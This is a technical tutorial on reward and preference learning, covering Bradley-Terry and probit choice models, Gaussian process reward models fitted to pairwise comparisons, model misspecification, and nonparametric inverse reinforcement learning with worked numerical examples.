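# Nonparametric reward and preference models, and the misspecification they leave in place

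## The two assumptions inside a model of someone's preferences

Reward learning uses what a person chooses or does to estimate a function that scores options by how much the person wants them. The score is called the reward. Economists, who fit similar functions to the choices of shoppers and commuters, call it utility. Some of the data are comparisons, in which a person sees two movements of a robot arm, or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. Other data are demonstrations, in which the person performs the task and an algorithm infers a reward that would explain the actions. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Engineers use these methods because writing down a good reward by hand is hard, and because most people find it easier to compare two options than to score either one.

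A dataset records only people's choices, so inferring a reward function from it requires two assumptions. The first is a hypothesis class, the set of reward functions the model can represent. The second is a response model, the rule that turns rewards into the probability of each choice. For example, a modeller might allow only rewards that are weighted sums of a few measured features, and assume that people choose the better option more reliably when the difference in reward is larger. Either assumption can be wrong even if the other is correct.

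### From reward to choice

For comparisons the usual response model is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers option A to option B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

where r is the reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The curve that converts a difference in reward into a probability is the link function, and here it is the logistic function. Since only the difference enters, adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, and no quantity of comparisons can settle where zero lies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this model as the basis of the most common objective for training reward models.

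The formula follows from a story about noise. In a random utility model, which *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) counts among the most common models of human behaviour in econometrics and marketing, each option's worth to the person is partly random, and the person takes whichever option comes out higher. Suppose that the noise is independent for each option and follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such noises is logistic, and the Bradley-Terry model results. Suppose instead that each noise is normal with standard deviation σ. The difference then has standard deviation √2σ, and the result is the probit model:

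P(A over B) = Φ([r(A) − r(B)] / √2σ)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. With √2σ set to 1.7 the two curves nearly coincide for small leads. They part company in the tails. At a lead of 6, the Bradley-Terry model expects the worse option to win about once in 400 comparisons, and the probit model about once in 5,000, so one careless answer to an easy question counts for much more under probit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading the logistic curve literally: it is a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, and using it commits nobody to the view that human values are scalar or logistic.

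For more than two options, and for demonstrations, the standard assumption is that the person is Boltzmann-rational:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

with the sum running over every available option c′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks well. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows the best option takes all the probability. With two options and β = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model again. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how much fits under the one formula once the modeller names the options. Someone who switches a robot off had two of them, pressing the button or doing nothing, and each corresponds to a path that the robot would have followed. Someone who demonstrates a task had, implicitly, every path that they could have performed. Nobody sees that implicit set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about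 it can spoil the inference, so the choice set belongs to the response model as much as the curve does. When a person acts step by step, a common variant puts the long-run value of an action in the exponent instead of the reward.

Some mistakes in a response model do very little harm, but getting the form of the rule wrong can do more. Under Boltzmann-rationality, behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward, so a learner that assumes β = 1 for a person whose true β is 2 recovers a reward twice as large as the true one, with every ranking intact. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about demonstrators who are more or less random than the learner assumes.

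### A golf shot that a weighted sum cannot favour

The hypothesis class can fail even when the response model is perfect. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) had people teach a one-armed robot a variant of mini-golf. Eight targets lay in front of the robot, and each person privately gave them distinct scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations. It could vary the speed and angle of its shot, and it learned by showing people pairs of shots and asking which was better.

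Suppose that the reward is linear in those two inputs:

r(speed, angle) = w₁ × speed + w₂ × angle

The shot that reaches a target near the middle of the robot's range lies halfway, in both speed and angle, between two other shots the robot could make. Because the reward is linear, the middle shot's reward is the average of the other two, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. Whatever the weights, some shot at the edge of the range does at least as well. A linear reward can favour harder shots or shots further left, but it can never favour medium shots over both extremes. If a person's favourite target is in the middle, a robot maximising the fitted reward would still send the ball to a corner, even if the person had answered a million questions without error.

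A designer could make the weighted sum work by adding better features, such as the distance from the ball to each target. That requires knowing in advance where the targets are and that distance to them matters. Bıyık and colleagues kept speed and angle as the only inputs but didn't require the reward to be linear in them, and the resulting reward predicted people's answers better than the linear one.

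### Letting the reward take almost any shape

The linear reward is parametric: it has a fixed set of adjustable numbers, here two weights, however much data arrives. (A neural network is parametric too in this sense, though far more flexible.) A nonparametric model is one whose complexity can grow with the data. With n different options in the dataset, a typical nonparametric estimate of the reward of a new option x is

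r̂(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

so that each option the person has judged brings one more adjustable number α with it.

The function k is the kernel. It sets how strongly the model expects the rewards of two options to resemble each other. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the options, s² governs how widely rewards vary, and ℓ, the length scale, governs how fast the resemblance fades. Two golf shots one length scale apart have rewards with a correlation of 0.61. At three length scales the correlation is 0.01, and an answer about one shot carries almost no information about the other.

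A Gaussian process, or GP, turns a kernel into a probability distribution over whole functions. Its defining property is that the rewards of any finite set of options are jointly normal:

(r(x₁), …, r(xₙ)) ~ N(0, K), where the entry of K in row i and column j is k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Before any data come in, this distribution serves as the prior, written p(r). It gives some probability to a reward that peaks in the middle of the range, some to one with three separate peaks, and some to one that is close to a straight slope. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the person's choices to give the posterior, the distribution over reward functions that remains after taking the data into account:

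p(r | choices) ∝ p(choices | r) × p(r)

The two assumptions appear here as separate factors. The hypothesis class is in the prior, p(r), and the response model is p(choices | r), the probability of the recorded answers if r were the true reward. A modeller can change one and keep the other. In *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) derive nine models of preference and choice by varying the response model while keeping a GP prior. Replacing a linear reward with a GP instead relaxes the hypothesis class and leaves the response model unchanged. In the golf study, the response model was a probit model with the same amount of noise on every question.

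A GP reward can take almost any shape, but only as a function of the inputs it receives. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away because she wants it to keep its distance from her. The robot's candidate rewards don't account for distance from people, so the push seems unrelated to any of them, and a robot that learns from it anyway updates its reward in ways she never intended. A GP would have the same problem unless its inputs included some information about where she stands.

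### When no setting of the model is right

A model is misspecified when no setting of its reward and response models matches the process that produced the data. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model has too little data for its complexity and fits noise. Collecting more data fixes overfitting but not misspecification. For example, a straight line fitted to points on a parabola converges as the number of points grows, but its slope still depends on which stretch of the parabola the points came from.

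A Bayesian posterior does not automatically protect against misspecification. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains that methods that track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is correct without testing whether any of them is. The posterior can therefore be narrow even when every hypothesis is wrong.

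A flexible function fits the parabola easily, but Steinhardt's other example is harder. Shoppers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include temperatures. A fitted model might attribute the preference to something else that varies with the weather. It might instead become less certain about utility, or push the utilities of all the drinks closer together so that noise explains more of the choices. Any of these can keep predictions good on similar data while distorting the inferred utilities.

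Steinhardt and Evans applied the argument to inverse reinforcement learning in an essay that the AI Alignment Forum reposted in 2018. They warn that predicting observed choices well does not show that a model has inferred the unobserved reward correctly. A wrong assumption about a person's beliefs can be enough to make the inferred reward wrong. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a model that assumes people know everything relevant will infer that the person wanted a walk.

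Steinhardt and Evans worked through one case numerically. Alice has nine days to write a paper. The work takes 1 unit of effort, and finishing brings a reward R, less a tiny penalty for each day of delay. A fully rational Alice would write it on the first day or never, but this Alice waits until the last possible day. They fitted a model in which she acts optimally apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After she had waited six days, the posterior put nearly all its weight on R being less than the effort required, meaning that she does not care about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the model could then explain her choices only as very noisy. In a second model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to give extra weight to immediate effort), the posterior never settled on indifference.

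R in this example is a single free number, so it has no restrictive shape to loosen, and replacing it with a GP would have changed nothing. The whole error came from the response model. Alice's kind of mismatch is not unusual. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* points out that the most common response models, including Boltzmann-rationality, are all much simpler than the real relation between preferences and behaviour. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), even the studies that try to learn how people err have assumed that a person's way of acting stays fixed over time.

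In another of Steinhardt and Evans's cases, somebody spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, and a model with the right goal but a slightly wrong account of the plan could easily score lower. Steinhardt and Evans grant that it is reasonable to expect the right goal to also predict finer details, such as how the person goes about the work, but they point to language modelling, where models built on grammatical structure had predicted the next word worse than models that ignored it. This analogy is only suggestive, but a flexible reward function probably makes it easier to infer the wrong goal in such cases, since it can attach value to the boring task itself.

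Utilities fitted to a language model's choices can predict those choices accurately and still not match how the model behaves. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the pairwise choices of seven language models and predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy on average, yet it reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behavior.

Steinhardt proposes judging an inferred reward by how well it predicts behaviour across many different situations, including ones that the data do not cover. This would expose the mistake about the boring task, because the wrong reward predicts that the person would ignore a short cut to the goal. It would not help with Bob, a smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's essay who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps out of denial or a belief that he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking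 and the theory that he is addicted and does not value it both predict his behaviour well in a wide range of circumstances. His reward is therefore not identifiable, meaning that no amount of this kind of data would determine it uniquely. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard methods would miss his values even if they could learn from an infinite series of random hypothetical scenarios.

Some errors fall between the golf shot and Bob, and a better response model can remove them. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports one that disappeared, on the same comparisons, once the likelihood matched the rule the judge was using. Outside a simulation, the modeller isn't given that rule. Anyone fitting a GP to a real person's choices therefore needs to know which errors will remain even when the reward can take any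 shape.

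## Fitting a Gaussian process to pairwise comparisons

The usual way to fit a GP reward to comparisons comes from *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005). The paper infers the rewards of n distinct options from m comparisons among them, using a joint normal prior N(0, K) on the rewards. The kernel is the squared exponential with every prior variance fixed at 1, which leaves one parameter to adjust, κ = 1/ℓ², where ℓ is the length scale.

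The response model is probit, with normal noise of variance σ² added to each reward. The likelihood of the dataset is the product of the choice probabilities for the m comparisons.

Writing the likelihood as a product also assumes that the disturbances are drawn anew for every comparison. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated a case where this assumption fails. Someone compares room temperatures, and each temperature has the same disturbance in every comparison, as a draft in the house might cause. With 80 random pairs, the product-form model fitted the disturbances as if they were part of the utility, and its error bars were too narrow.

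Suppose a person chooses among three routes home, x, y and z. Each route's reward has prior variance 1, and the prior covariances are k(x,y) = 0.5, k(x,z) = 0.8 and k(y,z) = 0.4, so z is more similar to x than to y. The noise satisfies 2σ² = 1. The only data is one comparison, in which the person chose x over y.

The likelihood, Φ(d), depends only on the gap d = r(x) − r(y). Before the choice is observed, d has mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.

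### The most probable rewards

Chu and Ghahramani first look for the peak of the posterior, the single most probable set of rewards. Taking the logarithm of prior times likelihood and flipping the sign turns this into minimising

S(r) = −Σ ln Φ([r(vₖ) − r(uₖ)] / √2σ) + ½ rᵀK⁻¹r

where vₖ is the winner and uₖ the loser of comparison k. The sum is large when the rewards make the recorded choices improbable. The second term is large when the rewards are improbable under the prior, for example when two similar options get very different values. Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, so it has no false minima, and a standard Newton search will find the peak.

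For the three routes, S reduces to −ln Φ(d) + d²/2. Setting its derivative to zero gives

d = φ(d) / Φ(d)

where φ is the normal density. At d = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0.509, slightly too high, and the two sides agree at d = 0.506.

The individual rewards at the peak are weighted sums of kernel values, with weights of 0.506 on x and −0.506 on y:

- r̂(x) = 0.506 × 1 − 0.506 × 0.5 = 0.253
- r̂(y) = 0.506 × 0.5 − 0.506 × 1 = −0.253
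- r̂(z) = 0.506 × 0.8 − 0.506 × 0.4 = 0.202

So z already leads y by 0.455, purely because it resembles the route that won.

### From a peak to a distribution

The peak alone doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is, so the Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Its covariance is (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹, where Λ holds the second derivatives of the summed term in S. In the example, the prior contributes a curvature of 1 and the one observed choice contributes (φ/Φ)² + d × φ/Φ = 0.512, so the approximate variance of d is 1/1.512 = 0.661, down from 1 under the prior.

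To predict a new choice between any two options a and b, Chu and Ghahramani use

P(a over b) = Φ([μ(a) − μ(b)] / √(2σ² + V))

where μ is the approximate posterior mean and V the remaining variance of r(a) − r(b). A larger V pulls the prediction towards 50%. If the person faces x and y again, the prediction is Φ(0.506 / √1.661) = 0.653. Someone who used the peak alone and ignored V would get 0.694, which is overconfident after a single answer. For z against y, a pair that nobody has tested, V is 0.926 and the prediction is 0.629.

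### The exact posterior is lopsided

The true posterior is skewed, so a normal distribution can only approximate it. The exact density of d after the choice is 2φ(d)Φ(d), which is a skew-normal distribution. The bell curve φ(d) is multiplied by Φ(d), which rises from left to right and so reduces the density on the left. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) proved that a GP prior and a probit likelihood always give a posterior that is exactly a skew Gaussian process, meaning that the rewards of any finite set of options follow a skewed version of the joint normal.

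The example shows where the skew comes from. Let s = d + ε, where ε is the noise in the person's choice and has variance 1. Before the choice, s is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The observation that x won tells us only that s was positive, so the posterior is a joint normal distribution restricted to the cases where s is positive.

Posterior means then take two steps. The average of s, given that it is positive, is √2 × √(2/π) = 1.128. Each reward shifts by 1.128 times its covariance with s, divided by the variance of s:

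- x: (1 − 0.5) / 2 × 1.128 = +0.282
- y: (0.5 − 1) / 2 × 1.128 = −0.282
- z: (0.8 − 0.4) / 2 × 1.128 = +0.226

The exact mean gap between x and y is 0.564, and z leads y by 0.508. The chance that x wins again is the average of Φ(d) over the posterior, or 2∫φ(d)Φ(d)² dd. Without the factor of 2, the integral is the probability that a particular one of three independent standard normal draws is the largest, which is 1/3, so x wins again with probability 2/3.

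| After one choice of x over y | Exact | Laplace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of r(x) − r(y) | 0.564 | 0.506 |
| Variance of r(x) − r(y) | 0.682 | 0.661 |
| Chance that x beats y again | 0.667 | 0.653 |
| Mean of r(z) − r(y) | 0.508 | 0.455 |
| Chance that z beats y | 0.641 | 0.629 |

These differences are small enough to ignore, but they grow as the prior becomes wide relative to the noise, that is, when the modeller expects large differences in reward and few mistakes. Suppose that x and y each have prior variance 50 and are unrelated, with the noise unchanged. After the same single choice, the exact mean gap is 7.9 and the chance of a repeat is 96%, while the Laplace approximation gives 2.4 and 72%. The posterior now has a long right tail, and a normal curve fitted at the peak misses most of it.

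Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems*, used that prior variance in a test with 45 comparisons among 25 points on a wavy curve. They computed the exact posterior and two normal approximations to it, Laplace and expectation propagation, all from the same prior. Neither approximation matched the exact posterior, which was skewed. Across their examples, Laplace tended to understate the uncertainty and expectation propagation to overstate it. *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2023), by a different group, also found that normal approximations mispredict the probabilities of comparison outcomes.

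The posterior has an exact formula, but it isn't easy to compute because its normalising constant is an m-dimensional normal probability. Sampling avoids computing that constant. The method follows the logic of s above. It first draws m noisy gaps, one per comparison, from their joint normal distribution restricted to positive values. It then converts them into rewards with a fixed linear formula and adds an independent normal draw for whatever the comparisons leave undetermined.

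The restricted draw is the hard step, because drawing freely and discarding every set that contains a negative value takes exponentially longer as the number of comparisons grows. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a sampler that computes in advance which part of each move stays inside the permitted region, so it discards no draws. The restricted draws don't depend on which option the modeller is predicting, so the same batch can be reused for every new option.

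Sampling therefore gives a more accurate mean and spread, and better choice probabilities. This matters most to someone who will act on the uncertainty as well as the best guess. Sampling is slower, however. In timing tests on a related classification problem with 1,000 to 4,500 data points, Laplace was the fastest of five methods, though the skew-GP sampler overtook expectation propagation above about 2,200 points. *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes* improved on the sampler but found that sampling time can still be a bottleneck. Laplace remains in use, for instance in *DT-PBO* (2025), which models preferences with a decision tree instead of a GP.

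Either way, "exact" means exact only for the assumed response model.

### Setting the length scale and the noise level

So far κ and σ have been given. Chu and Ghahramani choose them by maximising the evidence, the probability of the recorded choices averaged over the prior:

p(choices | κ, σ) = ∫ p(choices | r, σ) p(r | κ) dr

Settings score well if the prior they define gives high probability to the person's actual choices. This differs from picking the settings whose best-fitting reward matches the data most closely. A very short length scale lets the reward fit almost anything, but it also spreads the prior over many patterns of choice that never happened.

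With a single comparison, the evidence is exactly 1/2 for every kernel and every noise level, because a prior with mean zero gives both options the same chance of being picked. (The Laplace formula gives 0.496 for the three routes.) One answer therefore provides no information about the length scale, but a second can. If the person next picks z over y, the evidence for both choices together is 0.321 under the kernel above and 0.304 under a kernel that treats the three routes as unrelated. If the person picks y over z instead, the figures are 0.179 and 0.196, so the unrelated kernel has the higher evidence. The evidence is higher for kernels that group options that win and lose together, but each answer changes the comparison between kernels only a little.

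The objective in this search isn't guaranteed to be convex, so Chu and Ghahramani advise trying several starting points and keeping the result with the highest evidence. The exact evidence is also impractical to compute for larger datasets. Benavoli and colleagues report that the standard numerical methods for computing it handle a few hundred observations, and for more they use a lower bound computed on random blocks of 70. Benavoli and Azzimonti use the Laplace approximation for this step, even though they sample the posterior itself. In practice, an exact posterior therefore usually depends on a length scale chosen using approximate evidence.

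The fitted noise level σ is also somewhat suspect. As with β in the Boltzmann-rational model, the data can determine only the size of reward differences relative to the noise. If a person gives many contradictory answers, the fit will have a large σ and nearly flat predictions. The fit is the same whether the person was careless or responded consistently to something the inputs leave out.

### The 2005 experiments

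Chu and Ghahramani tested the method on five datasets built for predicting numbers, such as house prices in Boston. They treated the item with the higher number in each pair as the preferred one. They trained on 100 to 1,000 pairs, tested on 20,000 others, and repeated this 20 times with new random pairs. Their baseline was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds the widest margin between winners and losers. The last column of the table gives results for a kernel with a separate learned weight for each feature.

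| Dataset | Training pairs | Features | SVM error | GP error | GP error, learned feature weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyrimidines | 100 | 27 | 16.01% | 14.43% | 16.56% |
| Triazines | 300 | 60 | 20.37% | 17.78% | 18.26% |
| Machine CPU | 500 | 6 | 15.31% | 12.12% | 12.86% |
| Boston Housing | 700 | 13 | 13.30% | 12.85% | 10.44% |
| Abalone | 1,000 | 10 | 18.76% | 17.29% | 17.35% |

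The plain GP had lower error than the SVM on all five datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on Triazines, Machine CPU and Abalone. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The SVM used the same kind of kernel as the GP, so they don't show how much flexibility reduces error compared with a linear reward.

The experiments also provide very little evidence about people. A fixed number decided every comparison, so the simulated person answered consistently and without mistakes. The probit model fits such answers well because, as Benavoli and Azzimonti show, it approaches the rule that the better option always wins as σ shrinks towards zero. The experiments tested whether a GP can learn the shape of a reward when the response model is essentially right.

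In a sixth dataset, which came closer to human judgement, experts had graded 201 medical documents by their relevance to a query. The algorithms learned from pairs of documents with different grades, and the two methods had similar error rates. The GP's computing time hardly changed between 100 and 1,000 pairs, because it depends mostly on the number of distinct documents, while the SVM's grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power 2.2. Chu and Ghahramani used a linear kernel for both methods on this dataset, which makes the reward a weighted sum of the features again, here 576 word frequencies. A GP reward model with a linear kernel has none of the flexibility that people usually want from a GP.

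### What a flexible reward still assumes

With a suitable kernel, a GP can fit a utility function with several peaks. Benavoli and Azzimonti invented a person whose utility for room temperature has three, for exercising, working and relaxing. They generated 19 comparisons between whole-degree temperatures from 10 to 25°C, with probit noise that made two of the answers wrong. None of the comparisons involved 18°C, and the fitted GP's prediction of whether the person prefers 20°C to 18°C was appropriately uncertain. With 40 comparisons, it predicted the correct preference with near certainty. A linear utility would fail here, as it did with the golf shots.

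A Gaussian process is still limited by its inputs, as with the robot arm that had no information about where the person stood. If two routes home have identical inputs, their rewards have a correlation of 1, and the predicted chance of the person choosing each one stays at 50%, however often they avoid the route that passes a kennel of barking dogs.

The length scale causes a less permanent error. A fan might run well at speeds 4 and 6 but rattle at speed 5, so that the person sharply dislikes speed 5. With a squared exponential kernel, prior variance 1, 2σ² = 1 and a length scale of 5 speed settings, the rewards of neighbouring speeds have a prior correlation of 0.98. The amount by which speed 5 falls below the average of its two neighbours has a prior standard deviation of only 0.034, so a dip of one unit would be 29 standard deviations from the mean.

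Now suppose the person rejects speed 5 in ten comparisons with speed 4 and ten with speed 6. After these 20 answers, the model's predicted chance that speed 4 beats speed 5 next time is 51% (fitted with the Laplace approximation). It rises to 56% after 200 such answers and 80% after 2,000. With a length scale of half a setting, it is already 94% after the first 20.

The dip is still inside the hypothesis class and the prediction moves in the right direction, so more data can remove this error, though far too slowly to be much use. Fitting the length scale works better. On those first 20 answers, the evidence for the short length scale is tens of thousands of times higher than for the long one.

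This works only if someone asked about speed 5. If all the questions concerned other speeds, where the person's reward changes gently, the evidence could well favour a long length scale. The model would then estimate the reward at speed 5 from the neighbouring speeds. If it knew the rewards of speeds 4 and 6 exactly, its standard deviation for speed 5 would be about 0.03 with the long length scale and 0.98 with the short one. The fitted reward would miss the rattle, and the narrow error bar would not reveal the mistake. Using a single length scale for the whole range makes this worse, because no single value suits a reward that is smooth nearly everywhere and sharp in one spot.

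Learned feature weights add more structure. Chu and Ghahramani's version of the kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−½ Σ κⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²)

with one weight κⱼ for each feature j, so that a weight near zero removes that feature from the comparison. This helps when some features really are irrelevant, which may be why the error on Boston Housing fell from 12.85% to 10.44%. But it also means more numbers to choose. For Pyrimidines it meant fitting 28 settings to 100 comparisons, and the average error rose from 14.43% to 16.56%, although the results varied by about two points between repetitions, so that rise could be chance.

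The weights also extend what was true of the tested options to untested ones. If a fan's noise made no difference in comparisons someone made during the day, the weight on noise may end up near zero. The model would then confidently predict that noise makes no difference at night either.

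## Learning a flexible reward from demonstrations

People often choose an action for its later consequences, as a driver may change lanes because of a slow lorry half a mile ahead. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore models the person as acting in a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm receives everything except the reward, along with some paths the person took, and looks for a reward that would explain those paths.

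Any set of demonstrations is consistent with many rewards. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) notes that a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any demonstration. A response model rules out some of these rewards, and the choice among the rest depends on the prior.

### From rewards to actions

A widely used response model comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of the total reward along it. To turn this into probabilities for single actions, the algorithm solves the "soft" Bellman equations:

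Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first sum runs over possible next states s′ and the second over actions. Q is the long-run value of an action, and V is the value of being in a state. The ordinary Bellman equation sets V to the largest Q. Under the soft version, the person acts almost deterministically when one action is much better than the others and almost at random when the actions are about equally good.

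The choice between the soft and ordinary Bellman equations affects the inferred reward. Suppose a walker reaches a fork where the left branch is a single path home and the right branch leads to a park with three paths home. All four routes have a total reward of 0 (with γ = 1). The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of 1/4, so it predicts that the walker will turn right 75% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational model that uses the ordinary Bellman equation compares only the best continuation on each side, so it predicts 50%. If the walker turns right half the time, the ordinary version infers that the branches are equally good, while the maximum-entropy model infers that the left route's reward is ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than that of each route through the park. Both models fit the turns at the fork perfectly, so a more flexible reward can't show which model is correct.

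### A Gaussian process in place of the weighted sum

Ziebart's model came with a linear reward. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced it with a GP over the features of each state. Their algorithm, GPIRL, doesn't give every state its own free reward. It adjusts the rewards u at a smaller set of "inducing points", and the GP fills in the others. The inducing points are the feature values of every state on the demonstrated paths, plus some random ones. The kernel has a learned weight for each feature, as in one of Chu and Ghahramani's versions, and a learned overall variance. Each round of the fit goes as follows:

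1. Take the current values of u and the kernel settings θ.
2. Compute the reward of every state as r = K(r,u) K(u,u)⁻¹ u, where K(r,u) holds the kernel values between all states and the inducing points, and K(u,u) those among the inducing points.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equations for Q and V under that reward.
4. Compute the score, Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + ln p(u, θ), where the sum runs over the demonstrated actions.
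5. Change u and θ together in the direction that raises the score, and repeat.

The response model enters in step 3 and in the first term of step 4, which are the same in the linear maximum-entropy method. That method differs in the prior and in step 2, where it sets r to a weighted sum of features. GPIRL therefore allows a wider class of reward functions but keeps that method's entire model of how people act.

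Inducing points keep the computation manageable. Inverting K(u,u) takes time cubic in the number of inducing points, but the GP's computation time grows only linearly with the number of states. If the true reward took two values, two well-placed points could represent it.

When u and θ are fitted together, the feature weights can all shrink towards zero. Every state then gets the same reward, and the prior density of u can grow without limit however badly the reward fits the data. Chu and Ghahramani avoided this problem by averaging over rewards when they chose the kernel. Levine and colleagues instead penalise kernels under which the reward at one inducing point is almost completely determined by the rewards at others. They add a separate penalty for putting weight on many features. The score can still have several peaks, so they restart the search from random points.

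They also pass each continuous feature through a learned S-shaped curve before computing the kernel. The reward can then vary quickly near one value of the feature and only slowly elsewhere, which would help in a case like the fan that rattled at a single speed.

GPIRL returns a single best reward function, with no estimate of its uncertainty. Step 2 uses only the GP's mean, though Levine and colleagues suggest the GP's variance could help a robot avoid states it knows little about or request demonstrations there.

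### Objectworld: 128 actions on 1,024 cells

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on "objectworld", a 32 × 32 grid scattered with objects that each have an inner and an outer colour. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The true reward is positive in cells within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2, negative in all other cells within 3 cells of outer colour 1, and zero everywhere else. All other colours are distractors. The features are distances to the nearest object of each colour, or yes/no versions of them such as "less than 3 cells away".

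A weighted sum of such features cannot represent this reward. Suppose the positive and negative values are +1 and −1. Being near colour 1 must then add −1, and being near colour 2 must add 2 to bring the total to +1. But a cell near only colour 2 would then get 2, when it should get 0.

Error was measured as the true reward an agent loses by planning with the learned reward function. With as few as 16 demonstrations of 8 steps each, GPIRL's rewards performed as well as the true reward, including on new grids with the objects in different places. With 32 demonstrations, GPIRL also stayed accurate as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12, which raised the number of yes/no features from 128 to 768. The linear maximum-entropy method improved with more demonstrations, up to the 128 tested, but still did worse than GPIRL.

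FIRL, an earlier method by the same three researchers, can learn nonlinear rewards but assumes the demonstrator always acts optimally. On objectworld, it learned an overly complicated reward under which the demonstrator's mistakes were optimal. A less flexible reward model would have been less able to fit those mistakes.

GPIRL had a large advantage here because Levine and colleagues sampled the objectworld demonstrations from the maximum-entropy model, so the simulated demonstrator made mistakes of the kind and at the rate that GPIRL assumes. The experiment is good evidence that a GP can recover a nonlinear reward from few demonstrations when the response model is correct, but it doesn't test what happens when that model is wrong.

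### A human driver following instructions

The highway experiment came closer to testing that. The task was to drive as fast as possible on a simulated three-lane road without exceeding twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. This reward is also nonlinear, since speed is good or bad depending on whether a police vehicle is nearby. With synthetic demonstrations, GPIRL was modestly better than earlier methods on the original road with yes/no features, but much better on new roads. The earlier methods had learned rewards that worked on the original road but depended on the wrong features.

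Levine and colleagues then used 2 to 16 demonstrations by a human, and GPIRL again did better than the alternatives. Because its performance was similar with human and synthetic demonstrations, they suggest that the maximum-entropy model reasonably describes how people fall short of optimal behaviour.

The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. The demonstrator was following a prescribed policy, which Levine and colleagues describe in a video published with the paper as not exceeding speed 2 near police cars. Prescribing the policy made it possible to score the learned reward against a true one, but it also removed most of the ways in which people's choices depart from their preferences. Someone steering a simulated car under a known rule may react late or misjudge a distance, and random noise describes such errors fairly well. Nothing in the task would tempt them to procrastinate,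 as Alice did over her paper, or lead them to act on a false belief about the road.

Levine and colleagues also say that they chose tasks that would be hard for linear rewards, and that a linear method should do about as well as theirs when someone already knows the right features.

### Building the features

Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the weighted sum but learn its features from data. An expert supplies simple yes/no features, and the algorithm combines them into composites using "and" and "not". The prior on composites is an Indian buffet process, which sets no limit on their number. The process takes the simple features in turn. The m-th feature joins each existing composite with probability n/m, where n is the number of features already in that composite, and then starts a random number of new composites,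 α/m on average. With 128 simple features and α = 1, the prior mean is about 5.4 composites, but the number inferred from data can be higher or lower.

The number and contents of the composites are open-ended, but the list of simple features is fixed. The response model is also fixed, as a Boltzmann-rational model that uses the ordinary Bellman equation.

On objectworld, this method produced four composites, while FIRL needed 21. The two most heavily weighted of the four were exactly the two conditions in the true reward. A person can read such a reward directly, which is hard with a GP. The method matched GPIRL's accuracy when the demonstrations were optimal.

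Choi and Kim also tested a demonstrator that acted at random with probability 0.2 and otherwise chose the best action. Neither method's response model describes this behaviour, and Choi and Kim's method did better than GPIRL in this test. They conjecture that their method's likelihood is more robust to noise. That may be right, but the methods also have different priors, and the true reward had exactly the and/not form that Choi and Kim's prior favours.

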